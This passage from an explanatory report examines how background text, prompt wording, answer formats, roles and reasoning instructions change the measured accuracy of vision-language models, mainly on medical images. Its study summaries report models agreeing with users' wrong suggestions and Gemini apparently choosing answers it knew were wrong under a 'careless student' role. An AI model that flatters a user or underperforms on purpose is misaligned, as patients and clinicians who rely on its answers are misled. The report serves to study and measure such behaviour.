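To separate the effect of the background text from that of the image, a researcher can run the same cases with the image only, with the text only, and with both. Comparing the combined results with the image-only results shows how much the text adds, and comparing them with the text-only results shows how much the image adds.

Suppose the inspector's model labels 35 of the 50 photographs correctly from the image alone and 40 when it also has the building's records. If it gets 24 right from the records alone, the photographs add 16 correct labels. If it gets 39 right from the records alone, the photographs add only one, and the score of 40 mostly measures how well the records predict cracks. Always answering "no crack" would get 20 right, so a records-only score near 20 means the records are of little use.

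Models often score high on questions about images when given only the text. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, tested 20 VLMs on questions with pictures, once with the pictures and once without. On the physicians' exam, 58.2% of answers were right both times, and only 10.7% were right with the picture and wrong without it. How much the pictures contributed varied sevenfold between professions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 55.3% on chest X-ray questions. A small version of MedGemma that received the X-rays scored 58.2%, while two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B, scored 65.0% and 68.8%.

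A text-only run can understate how much the text reveals about the answer, because some models decline to answer when the image is missing. Most models tested in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) scored above chance without the picture on questions from the NEJM Image Challenge, a medical picture quiz, but in one example GPT-4o was the only model that consistently refused to diagnose. Equal scores for "text only" and "both" are also ambiguous, because the model may ignore the image, or the image and the text may contain the same information.

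Covering up the image avoids the problem of leaving it out. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma on 200 masked skin images. The model should have declined to diagnose them, but in 88% of cases it defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the image before deciding, it declined in 72% of cases, up from 12%.

### Written findings, history and arrows on brain scans

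In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)* (2024 preprint, later published in *Radiology*), Schramm, Preis and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, on 30 brain MRI cases with difficult but verified diagnoses. They built seven prompts from four elements: the image, arrows drawn on its key findings, the patient's medical history, and a written description of what the scan showed. They ran each prompt three times per case and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three.

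| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image | 4.4% |
| Image with arrows | 2.2% |
| Image and history | 21.1% |
| Description | 56.7% |
| Image and description | 60.0% |
| History and description | 61.1% |
| Image with arrows, history and description | 67.8% |

Each percentage is based on 90 answers, so 4 answers were correct with the image alone, 51 with the description alone, and 54 with both. *Prompts matter*, an article in the trade publication Health Imaging, gives 69% for the fullest prompt in the journal version.

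Schramm and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how much each element multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The factors were about 83 for the description, 3.3 for the history, 2.1 for the image and 0.45 for the arrows. The effects of the image and the arrows were barely statistically significant, and neither was significant when the researchers scored answers by the rank of the correct diagnosis. Arrows therefore had no measurable benefit for GPT-4V, and may have hurt slightly.

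The factor of 3.3 makes the result for history look firmer than it is. In a direct comparison, the model did not do significantly better with the image and history (21.1%) than with the image alone (4.4%). Schramm and colleagues also did not test the history alone, so they can't show whether the model combined it with the image or guessed from the history.

Two neuroradiology residents wrote the descriptions after learning the diagnosis. They avoided terms specific to that diagnosis, but they still knew which features of the scan mattered. GPT-4V therefore received the result of an expert reading and had only to match it to a disease. A later study by the same group fits this explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that a language model's diagnoses improved with the experience of the person who wrote the findings.

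GPT-4V is several generations old and was tested on deliberately hard cases, so we can't infer from its 4.4% what a current model can see. Tests of current models still need a description-only prompt. Without one, the rise from 4.4% to 60.0% would have looked like evidence that a good prompt enables the model to read a scan.

### Age, sex and the patient's complaint

Many users can add a line about the patient to a prompt, even if few would write a full description of every image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. Each model read every image twice, once with a prompt that asked only for the most likely diagnosis and once with a prompt that also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists checked the answers for hallucinations, which they defined as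 findings absent from the image or a wrong identification of the scan type or body part.

| Model | Correct, image only | Correct, with context | Hallucination, image only | Hallucination, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22% | 36% | 60% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13% | 33% | 84% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12% | 27% | 84% | 73% |
| Google Vision AI | 9% | 23% | 87% | 72% |
| Perplexity AI | 10% | 19% | 87% | 79% |
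| LLaVA-Med | 2% | 19% | 82% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6% | 11% | 86% | 79% |

With context added, accuracy across all models rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 81% to 67%. The researchers did not test the models on the text alone, so the table does not show how much the image adds once the context is there. They interpret the results as a sign that the models relied on the text. The models often explained their diagnoses by the symptoms or the patient's age and pointed to no feature of the image. These explanations suggest the same, but the reasons a model gives may not match what determined its answer.

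The fall in hallucinations has a simpler partial explanation. Only the longer prompt named the type of scan, which would make it harder to mistake a CT for an MRI. It also asked which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis. The study did not separate the effects of these changes from that of the patient's details. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the answers between December 2024 and March 2025.

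A model can answer correctly even when its description of the image is wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2024) published an exam question on which GPT-4V overlooked an obvious adrenal lesion, described a liver lesion that did not exist and still chose the right option. In the study by von der Stück and colleagues, the findings Gemini described were consistent with its own diagnosis in 96% of cases, far more often than the diagnosis was right.

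### When the text is wrong

Image and text usually agree, which makes it hard to tell how much weight the model gives to each. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal, showed disease. After running the three-way comparison, they made the image and text conflict by replacing the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis.

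| Model | Image only | Text only | Both | Image with the wrong patient's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 83% | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50% | 80% | 81% | 20% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50% | 78% | 78% | 20% |

With the X-ray alone, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA did no better than random guessing, which would score 50%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than chance, but adding the X-ray to the text did not improve their scores, and their answers seldom followed the X-ray when it conflicted with the text. Giving GPT-5 the wrong patient's text turned 62% of its correct answers into errors. When Restrepo and colleagues kept the right text and swapped the X-ray instead, 82% of GPT-5's answers still matched the text. Telling the models to prioritize the image over the report made no meaningful difference.

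These results look worse than they would in ordinary use, for two reasons. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as clinical history in some places and as the radiology report in others. The dataset's labels come from software that reads the reports, so if the prompt included the report's findings, the text would almost certainly have contained the answer. The models could also reply only "yes" or "no", so they had no way to question a report from the wrong patient, as a radiologist might.

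Irrelevant text reduced accuracy less in the strongest models. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray and a brain MRI, to the prompt. GPT-5 wrote the reports to be misleading, with normal findings when the current X-ray was abnormal and vice versa. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, and the medical model MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%. Pasting in a whole patient file is therefore riskier with small models, including medical ones.

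Background information can also include the user's opinion, which can lower accuracy when it is wrong. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) added a sentence to each of 407 multiple-choice questions about medical images, in which the user favored a particular answer and gave a percentage for how sure they were. When that answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 56.8% for Gemini and from 82.6% to 71.0% for GPT-4o. Adding a persuasive but false justification lowered GPT-4o's accuracy further, to 64.2%. Correct suggestions raised accuracy, as expected of models that tend to agree with the user.

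Wrong suggestions lowered scores most on hard tasks. They took the small medical model MedGemma-4B from 47% to 0% on grading lesions, but had much less effect on recognising the type of scan. The more confidence the user claimed, the more MedGemma-4B moved towards the suggested answer. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Qwen2.5-VL did no better with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Having the model describe the image in an earlier turn did not help either. With a wrong but justified suggestion, MedGemma-4B scored 62.2% with the description and 64.3% without it. So a prompt that makes a model more willing to decline to answer when the image is masked may not protect it from a confident user.

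The same weakness can make a prompt look better than it is during refinement. If the inspector's template has a slot for the site engineer's opinion, and the engineer was right about most of the 50 photographs, the model can score well by repeating that opinion. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) provides one way to check for this, with 1,000 image-and-question pairs that include plain questions as well as versions with false suggestions and incorrect premises.

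### Stating the patient's skin type

Some context repeats what the image already shows. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested one such detail, skin type, on 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight, and the dataset groups them in pairs, from I–II (lightest) to V–VI (darkest). ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each evaluated every photograph four times (5,248 evaluations in total): with no skin type in the prompt, with the correct group, and with each of the two wrong groups.

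A blinded reviewer gave each answer 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if it came second, 1 if it came third and 0 if it was missing. The table shows how stating a skin type changed the odds of a higher score, compared with stating none. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

| Skin type in the prompt | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.16 | 0.95 to 1.40 |
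| Slightly wrong (one group away) | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.18 |
| Very wrong (two groups away) | 0.88 | 0.70 to 1.12 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The study rules out a large benefit from stating the skin type, but not a gain or loss of a few points, which could matter to a clinic that reads thousands of photographs. For a photograph with a 45% chance of having the right diagnosis in the model's top three, about ChatGPT's average without a label, the odds ratio of 1.16 for a correct label would raise that chance to 49% (confidence interval 44% to 53%). The odds ratio of 0.88 for a very wrong label would lower it to 42% (36% to 48%).

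The estimates are also in the order one would expect if the models used the label a little, with the correct label above no label and the very wrong label below it. Bhagwat and colleagues compared each prompt with the unlabelled one but did not directly compare correct labels with very wrong ones, which would be a more sensitive test. The pattern was weaker in a further analysis that weighted every photograph equally, where the very wrong label had an odds ratio of 0.93.

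An average can also hide an effect on particular patients. Without a skin-type label, Gemini's mean score on malignant lesions was 2.10 out of 3 for the lightest skin and 0.65 for the darkest. If naming the skin type improved scores for any group, it might be the patients with the darkest skin, but the study did not test whether the label's effect varied with skin type.

The one sign of harm came from 97 malignant lesions on the lightest and darkest skin. With the very wrong skin-type label, ChatGPT dropped the confirmed cancer from its top three diagnoses in ten cases and added it in two (P = 0.043), while Gemini dropped it in six and added it in five. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and each prompt ran only once per photograph, so some of the changes may be variation between runs. The result is still a reason to leave out a skin type that nobody has checked, since even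 the correct one seems to add little.

### Arrows, boxes and circles on the image

A user can also add context to the image itself by marking the part that matters. *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chest X-rays with two CLIP-type models. Unlike the VLMs discussed so far, these models don't generate text. They convert the image and each candidate caption, such as "A chest X-ray with signs of pleural effusion", into lists of numbers, and choose the caption whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

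The researchers drew thin red marks at the known location of each abnormality and compared this with cropping the image to the same area. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with a given finding above one without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for one of the models, BiomedCLIP, on four datasets.

| Dataset | No mark | Crop | Arrow | Box | Circle |
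|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest-GR (test set) | 0.621 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.775 |
| VinDr-CXR (test set) | 0.629 | 0.693 | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.727 |
| NIH14 | 0.705 | 0.758 | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| JSRT | 0.550 | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.519 | 0.555 |

Marks helped on the three datasets where the model had to name the abnormality, and they helped most when it was small. Mentioning the mark in the caption ("indicated by a red circle") usually helped a little more. On JSRT, where the model had to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones, scores stayed close to chance whatever the researchers drew, because the difficulty there is judging the nodule and a circle only shows where it is.

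Denner and colleagues chose the colour and line width of the marks by comparing scores on the PadChest-GR test set, so the results on that set are slightly too high. This can't explain the gain, because even images marked with the thickest lines, which did worst, scored well above the unmarked images. The marks still helped when the researchers moved them up to 25% off target.

The larger limitation is that every mark came from an annotation of a known abnormality. The experiment therefore shows that a CLIP-type model is better at naming a finding once somebody has located it, but gives no evidence that marks help to find one. The result is relevant to a radiologist who wants a name for a shadow they have noticed, but not to a clinic that wants to screen unread X-rays.

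Denner and colleagues suggest that arrows helped their models because the models had learned what marks mean from figures in medical articles, where arrows and circles are common and the captions refer to them. The difference in tasks may also explain why arrows didn't help GPT-4V, which had to come up with difficult diagnoses on its own, while the CLIP-type models only had to choose from a list. Training on marks can also help VLMs that write answers. In *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025), a model answered questions about medical images better after fine-tuning on marked images. A user would have to test whether a circle helps a current general-purpose VLM without such training, preferably against a crop of the same area.

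### When the source of the gain matters

Current models read images when the text leaves the answer open. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Chinese online medical consultations, leading models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone, and adding the patients' images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. Models specialised in medicine gained little. The heavy reliance on text in the chest X-ray study may therefore be partly due to how much that text revealed.

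For many users, it doesn't matter where the gain comes from. If the inspector has accurate records for every building and only wants correct labels, 40 right with the records is better than 35 without them. The source matters when new photographs will come without records, or when an expert has to look at the image to write the context, since the model then saves less work than its score suggests.

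A model's tendency to follow the text over the image matters most when the user wants the image to check the text. An inspector may photograph a surface because the records could be wrong, for instance when salt has reached a wall that the file lists as dry. A model that follows the file will miss the corrosion there, but its average accuracy will barely fall. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's prompts contained the wrong patient's text, and that GPT-5 performed as it did for Restrepo and colleagues, with 83% correct on the rest and 18% on those. Overall accuracy would be about 80%, only three points lower, but the model would get more than four in five of the cases with the wrong text wrong. The inspector can test for this by swapping the records of a few corroded and uncorroded surfaces and counting how often the model's label matches the swapped record.

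## How much do wording, answer format and reasoning instructions change the score?

Rewording a prompt can change a VLM's score by more than ten percentage points on the same images, and the line that asks for the answer often has the largest effect. Some of the gain can be real, because some wordings let the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. The score can also rise without better answers if the scoring program can find the answer in the new replies but could not in the old ones.

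### The same questions under 61 prompts

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran an unusually broad test of wording. They wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories, including option layouts, spelling mistakes, reasoning instructions, roles, threats and promises of a tip, and kept the images, questions and answer options the same. The questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar (1,500 questions about single images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects) and MVBench, which uses videos. They tested ten models, all from 2024. Eight were open, so anyone can download them, and two were proprietary, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

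The baseline was the simplest prompt, a single sentence after the question and options: "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Reporting only the best of 61 scores would flatter a model, so Ismithdeen and colleagues also calculated a trimmed mean. They sorted the N scores from lowest to highest, dropped the lowest and highest 10%, and averaged the rest:

trimmed mean = (X₍k+1₎ + … + X₍N−k₎) / (N − 2k), where k is 10% of N, rounded

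Two of the prompts are for video only, so 59 are used on the image benchmarks. The trimmed mean leaves out the 6 highest and 6 lowest scores and averages the middle 47. For GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, the trimmed mean is 57.8%, compared with 53.5% for the baseline and 68.0% for the best prompt.

To compare prompts across benchmarks of different difficulty, Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated relative accuracy by dividing each score by the baseline score and multiplying by 100. GPT-4o's best prompt scores 127 on this scale, a gain of 27% relative to the baseline but only 14.5 percentage points. The lower the baseline, the more these two figures differ. When the researchers averaged relative accuracy over the open models, they left out every value below 80, so a prompt that sharply reduced one small model's accuracy can still look harmless on average.

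### The line that asks for the answer

Ismithdeen and colleagues report shifts of up to 15% across five prompts that differ only in how they ask for the answer letter. The table gives accuracy on four-option MMMU-Pro for these prompts, the baseline and a step-by-step prompt. On the ten-option version, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores for the same five prompts ranged from 40.1% to 54.6%.

| How the prompt asks for the answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B (open) |
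|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: answer directly with the letter | 53.5% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Respond only with the letter | 52.7% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Respond only with the correct option, as a letter | 53.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| "Best Choice:" and the letter | 59.0% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Use the format "Answer:" and the letter | 61.3% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| End with a last line of "Answer:" and the letter | 66.2% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
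| Think step by step before answering | 66.5% | 65.9% | 58.8% |

Asking for the answer on the last line, without mentioning reasoning, worked almost as well as the step-by-step instruction in both proprietary models. This is probably because "respond only with the letter" forces the model to answer at once, while asking for a last line leaves room to reason first. Unreadable replies can't explain the low scores of the letter-only prompt, since a single letter is the easiest reply for a program to read. Current models that reason before every answer would probably gain less from switching to the last-line prompt.

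Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help open models. But their step-by-step prompt for these models ended by telling the model to respond only with the letter, which ruled out writing any reasoning. Asking for the answer on the last line is a fairer test, and it didn't help InternVL2.5-38B either.

The answer line also makes it harder to compare other prompts. Ismithdeen and colleagues advise users of proprietary models to mention penalties, because GPT-4o scored between 59.6% and 62.0% on MMMU-Pro, well above the baseline, when the prompt threatened a penalty for mistakes. The threat itself seems to have added nothing, since those prompts also asked for "Answer:" followed by the letter, and that format gave 61.3% without any threat.

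Structured prompt formats such as JSON tended to lower the scores of open models but not of proprietary ones. GPT-4o scored 53.7% when most of the instruction was misspelled ("Ansr with the optin lttr"). According to Ismithdeen and colleagues, proprietary models are more sensitive to the prompt because more intensive instruction tuning makes them follow its wording more closely.

### Roles among the 61 prompts

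One of the prompts gave the model the role of a renowned professor of computer vision. Ismithdeen and colleagues describe its effect as a slight loss of accuracy, although in their tables GPT-4o scores above its baseline with this role on all three benchmarks. The prompt also asked proprietary models to put the answer on the last line, so the fairer comparison is with a prompt that makes only that request. On MMMU-Pro, adding the role lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.2% to 60.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 65.8% to 55.5%, drops of about six and ten points respectively.

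In a separate check, Ismithdeen and colleagues deleted only the role "an advanced multimodal AI assistant" from four prompts. Accuracy on MMStar changed by at most half a point for either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5-8B. This isolates the effect of the role on images with known answers, but the role names no profession.

The role of a careless student who overlooks visual details had a much larger effect, cutting the two proprietary models' scores by about half on average across the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro with four options, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 58.3% to 18.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably following the role by avoiding answers it recognised as correct. Five of the six open models tested on MMMU-Pro lost less than five points. Low-knowledge roles often lowered scores in the text-only tests too.

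### Answers that the scorer cannot read

If a reply contains no permitted label, a scoring program usually marks it wrong, even when a person would accept the answer. An instruction on answer format can prevent this and raise the score without improving the model's image analysis.

In an invented example, the inspector's program accepts only the exact label. One photograph shows a rust-stained line above a steel bar, and the model replies: "The bar underneath is rusting and has split the concrete." The diagnosis is right, but the program counts an error because the reply contains no label. The inspector then tells the model to end with "Answer:" and one of the five labels. The model writes the same sentence, adds "Answer: corrosion crack", and is marked correct. If this happens with five of the 50 photographs, accuracy might rise from 60% to 70%. A person reading the replies would have scored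 both sets at 70%.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 113 images from cystoscopy, the inspection of the bladder with a camera. The models had to assign each image to one of seven classes, such as cystitis (inflammation) or polyps. One prompt only listed the classes, and the other began with a short description of each. ChatGPT-4o failed to give exactly one permitted answer for eight images with the plain list and for two with the descriptions. The study counted these failures as errors.

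They also grouped the classes into malignant and not malignant. With this grouping, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55.8% with the plain list to 59.3% with the descriptions. Nearly all of the gain came from the model giving valid answers more often, since accuracy among valid answers was 60.0% with the plain list and a calculated 60.4% with the descriptions.

Format instructions can also produce unreadable answers. Ismithdeen and colleagues used the placeholder "$LETTER" in many prompts, and the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, sometimes copied it instead of filling it in. When the prompt assigned the role of a seasoned politician, this error lowered the model's MMStar score by 21.3 points. Someone who saw only the score would have wrongly attributed the drop to the role.

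To guard against such errors, Ismithdeen and colleagues searched each reply for a letter and, if that failed, had GPT-4o mini infer which option the model meant. In a manual check of two models, the extracted letter matched a human reading in more than 99% of cases. However, they left out GPT-4o's refusals when calculating its accuracy, so its scores under different prompts may cover slightly different sets of questions.

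The inspector can check for format repair by counting and examining the unreadable replies under the old and new prompts. Scoring only the valid answers is also useful, but it overstates the accuracy of a model that declines hard cases. Shih and colleagues point out that a refusal may be safer than a guess when a doctor reviews the output. Format repair is especially worth checking for when the starting score is very low, as it is in some reports of large gains from automatic prompt optimisation.

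### Open questions, lists of options and described classes

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, recommend asking an open question rather than giving a list of permitted answers. In late 2024, they tested five products on 177 microscope images of blood, urine sediment and parasites, each with an arrow marking the object to identify. The images came from a Taiwanese programme that tests the quality of medical laboratories. The products were Grok-2, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perplexity Pro, a search tool that also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompt listed 20 options and asked for the number and name of one. Another asked an open question ("What is your diagnosis?"), and a third told the model to describe the object's features before diagnosing it.

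All five products scored higher with the open question than with the list. ChatGPT-4o rose from 60.5% to 72.3% and Gemini from 67.2% to 78.5%. Yang and colleagues report Gemini's gain as 17%, which is the relative increase; the absolute gain is 11.3 percentage points. Even that may be too high. Gemini's accuracy with the open question was 92.0% on urine, 75.5% on parasites and 64.1% on blood, which corresponds to 133 correct answers out of 177, or 75.1%. The gain would then be about eight points.

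The comparison is also unequal because the researchers scored the two formats differently. A choice from the list had to match the official diagnosis exactly. For the open question, two researchers who knew the correct diagnosis read each reply, accepted synonyms and settled ambiguous cases by discussion. The paper doesn't mention hiding from them which prompt had produced each reply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formats set different tasks, so the result reflects more than the wording. A fairer test would have someone who doesn't know the right answers match each free-text reply to one of the 20 options, then apply the same exact-match rule to both formats.

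The seven-class test by Shih and colleagues is a fairer comparison because both prompts asked the model to choose from the same list. Describing the classes in the prompt raised OpenAI's o3 from 46 correct answers out of 113 (40.7%) to 52 (46.0%). The other three models did slightly worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting two fewer right and ChatGPT-4o and MedGemma one fewer each.

With the plain list, o3 diagnosed papillary urothelial carcinoma, a common bladder cancer, in 58 images, although only 20 showed it. With descriptions, it did so in 49. It also recognised more polyps, papillomas and images that fitted none of the classes, nine more in total. But it missed three more cancers, and it identified none of the 17 non-urothelial cancers with either prompt. The descriptions seem to have made o3 less likely to diagnose papillary urothelial carcinoma, much as an assigned role can change how readily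 a model recommends emergency care. A clinic that cares most about missed cancers might prefer the plain list despite its lower score.

Even the choice between "yes or no" and "A or B" can change the score. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) asked small models 500 questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers as its first token, rather than reading a written reply, so every answer was readable. In one version they compared "yes" with "no", and in the other they added "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compared the letters.

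Using the letters lowered accuracy by 20.2 points in SmolVLM-256M and by 16.4 points in TinyLLaVA-1.1B. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. In an earlier run, Zeng and colleagues swapped which letter meant yes and which meant no. SmolVLM-256M then changed its yes-or-no answer on 401 of the 500 questions, so it was mostly choosing a letter regardless of its meaning. On 104 questions about charts, SmolVLM-500M's accuracy rose by one point with the letters, but 40 answers became correct and 39 became wrong.

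### Instructions to reason

*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on photographs and short case histories from 300 patients with mouth lesions and biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The direct prompt asked for the three most likely diagnoses. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason silently step by step first, and the self-reflection prompt told it to criticise and possibly revise its first answer. Two specialists diagnosed the same cases.

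| Method | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 49% | 70% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 55% | 82% |
| Self-reflection prompt | 49% | 73% |
| Human experts | 61% | 76% |

Hassanein and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among the four prompting methods, either for the first diagnosis (P = 0.41) or for the top three (P = 0.39), although they call prompting "a core determinant" of accuracy. The clearest effect was on quality ratings. Two pathologists who did not know which prompt had produced each list of diagnoses rated the chain-of-thought lists 0.88 points higher out of 10 than the direct ones.

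The significance tests may have less power than expected from a study of 300 patients. In the printed counts, four cases were right only with the chain-of-thought prompt and two only with the direct prompt. That net gain of two cases equals six percentage points only if there were about 33 cases. With 300 cases, a six-point gain would require a net gain of 18. If the same proportions held in all 300, 36 cases would be right only with the chain-of-thought prompt and 18 only with the direct prompt, and the McNemar test would give a P value of about 0.02. The study therefore doesn't establish that the chain-of-thought instruction improved accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a useful gain.

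Results from a study of eye-disease examinations seem more positive. According to Ophthalmology Times' *Reasoning prompts sharpen multimodal AI on bilingual ophthalmology exam questions* (2026), a team led by Kai Jin of Zhejiang University tested three models on 175 English and 141 Chinese questions, each with an image. Every model scored higher with a reasoning prompt in both languages. ChatGPT-5, for example, rose from 20.77 to 23.97 in English and from 19.95 to 22.00 in Chinese.

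These figures are total scores, not percentages of correct answers. They come from an automated marking scheme that covers accuracy, use of the data, logic, analysis of the options and safety. Most of those criteria reward a good explanation, so a model that shows its reasoning can earn more marks while choosing the same option. The article does not report correct choices separately.

Asking the model to describe the image before answering had mixed effects in the laboratory study. On blood smears, it raised Gemini's score from 64.1% with the open question to 72.4%, and ChatGPT-4o's from 61.5% to 70.5%. Both formats produced free text, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the list of options. But the gain was about seven images per model, and the researchers ran each prompt only once per image. On urine and parasite images, asking for a description first added less than two points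 and made the weaker models worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that a wrong description may lead the model to a wrong diagnosis.

Newer models can also lose accuracy when told to reason. *ActionLens* (2026), a benchmark about people's actions, tested two versions of Qwen3.5 on 1,194 multiple-choice questions. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 58.2% in the 4-billion-parameter version and from 65.9% to 62.9% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Every reply contained a readable answer, so formatting did not cause the loss. With the instruction, the larger model improved from 39.6% to 44.4% on questions about where people were looking, but fell from 76.4% to 60.8% on questions about how they were interacting.

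### One instruction, four commercial models

A test of commercial products suggests that a helpful instruction doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their consumer chat apps. Each chart had 61 copies of the letter E, and the model had to say which way each one pointed. They used two prompts that were identical except that one included a rule for working out the direction from the position of the letter's spine.

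| Model | Effect of the rule, fast mode | Effect of the rule, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | +24.9 points | +3.8 points |
| GPT | +0.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Claude | −8.3 points | −9.4 points |
| Gemini | −7.6 points | −12.9 points |

GPT already read the charts almost perfectly in fast mode, so the rule could raise its score only slightly. Grok gained most in fast mode, where it scored only 51.9% without the rule.

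The losses are less certain than one would expect from 50,420 judgements. On four of the six E charts, all the letters pointed the same way, and the models nearly always gave one answer for the whole chart. Each chart accounts for about a sixth of the judgements, so misreading one chart in half of the trials lowers the score by about eight points.

The interface also mattered. In an earlier test on the same charts through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it, whereas in the chat app scores were lower with the rule. The inspector should therefore test an instruction with the same model, mode and interface that will be used to label the real photographs.

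## What have studies that refined prompts by hand shown?

Studies that refined prompts by hand usually report higher accuracy, but few can show that the refinement caused it. Many changed several parts of the prompt at once or scored only the final version, and one retested only the cases the model had got wrong. The clearest gains come from two studies outside medicine, on road surfaces and satellite images, which scored every version of the prompt on the same images.

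In radiology, researchers commonly keep testing and revising a prompt until the answers stop improving or the score reaches a target, according to *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a 2025 review.

### Early studies changed everything at once

In *Enhancing Medical Task Performance in GPT-4V*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared simple and refined prompts on the same endoscopy, CT and MRI images. They ran each prompt three times, adding a point for each answer that matched the reference and subtracting one for each wrong answer. The ten highest-scoring strategies became their tips, such as stating the task, describing what each organ looks like and pointing the model to a region of the image. They illustrated the tips on selected images but did not test them on a large set, and picking the highest scores favours strategies that did well by chance.

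Chen and colleagues did check for leaked answers by telling GPT-4V to pretend that it had an image and asking it the same question. They also showed that a prompt containing "ring-shape" could fail this check, because the term could lead the model to the answer without a picture.

Two edits that help separately can make results worse when combined. Describing the organs helped GPT-4V name the tissues under coloured dots in a photograph of gallbladder surgery. But when the description called fat pale yellow, the model labelled every yellow dot as fat and did worse than with no description.

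Such interactions make prompts that combine several techniques even harder to interpret. The prompt in *Optimizing GPT-4 Turbo Diagnostic Accuracy in Neuroradiology through Prompt Engineering* used a role, steps and confidence levels, and asked for a list of five diagnoses. GPT-4 Turbo received the imaging findings as text, and its first diagnosis was right in 55.1% of 751 cases. The researchers tested only the prompt with all four parts, so it's unclear which parts helped.

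The researchers also report a rise in accuracy from 55.1% to 72.9%, but no answers changed. The higher figure covers only the 354 cases in which the model stated a confidence of at least 90%. The model was right in 258 of these and in 156 of the other 397 (39%). The stated confidence helped separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, which is useful if a radiologist handles the less confident cases.

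A large gain on one model may not carry over to a better one. In *Optimizing Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT* (2024), increasingly complex prompts raised the score of GPT-3.5, a text-only model, from 25% to 56.5% on 124 chest radiology cases. GPT-4's score rose only from 53.2% to 59.7%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.09).

### Ten rounds on five patients

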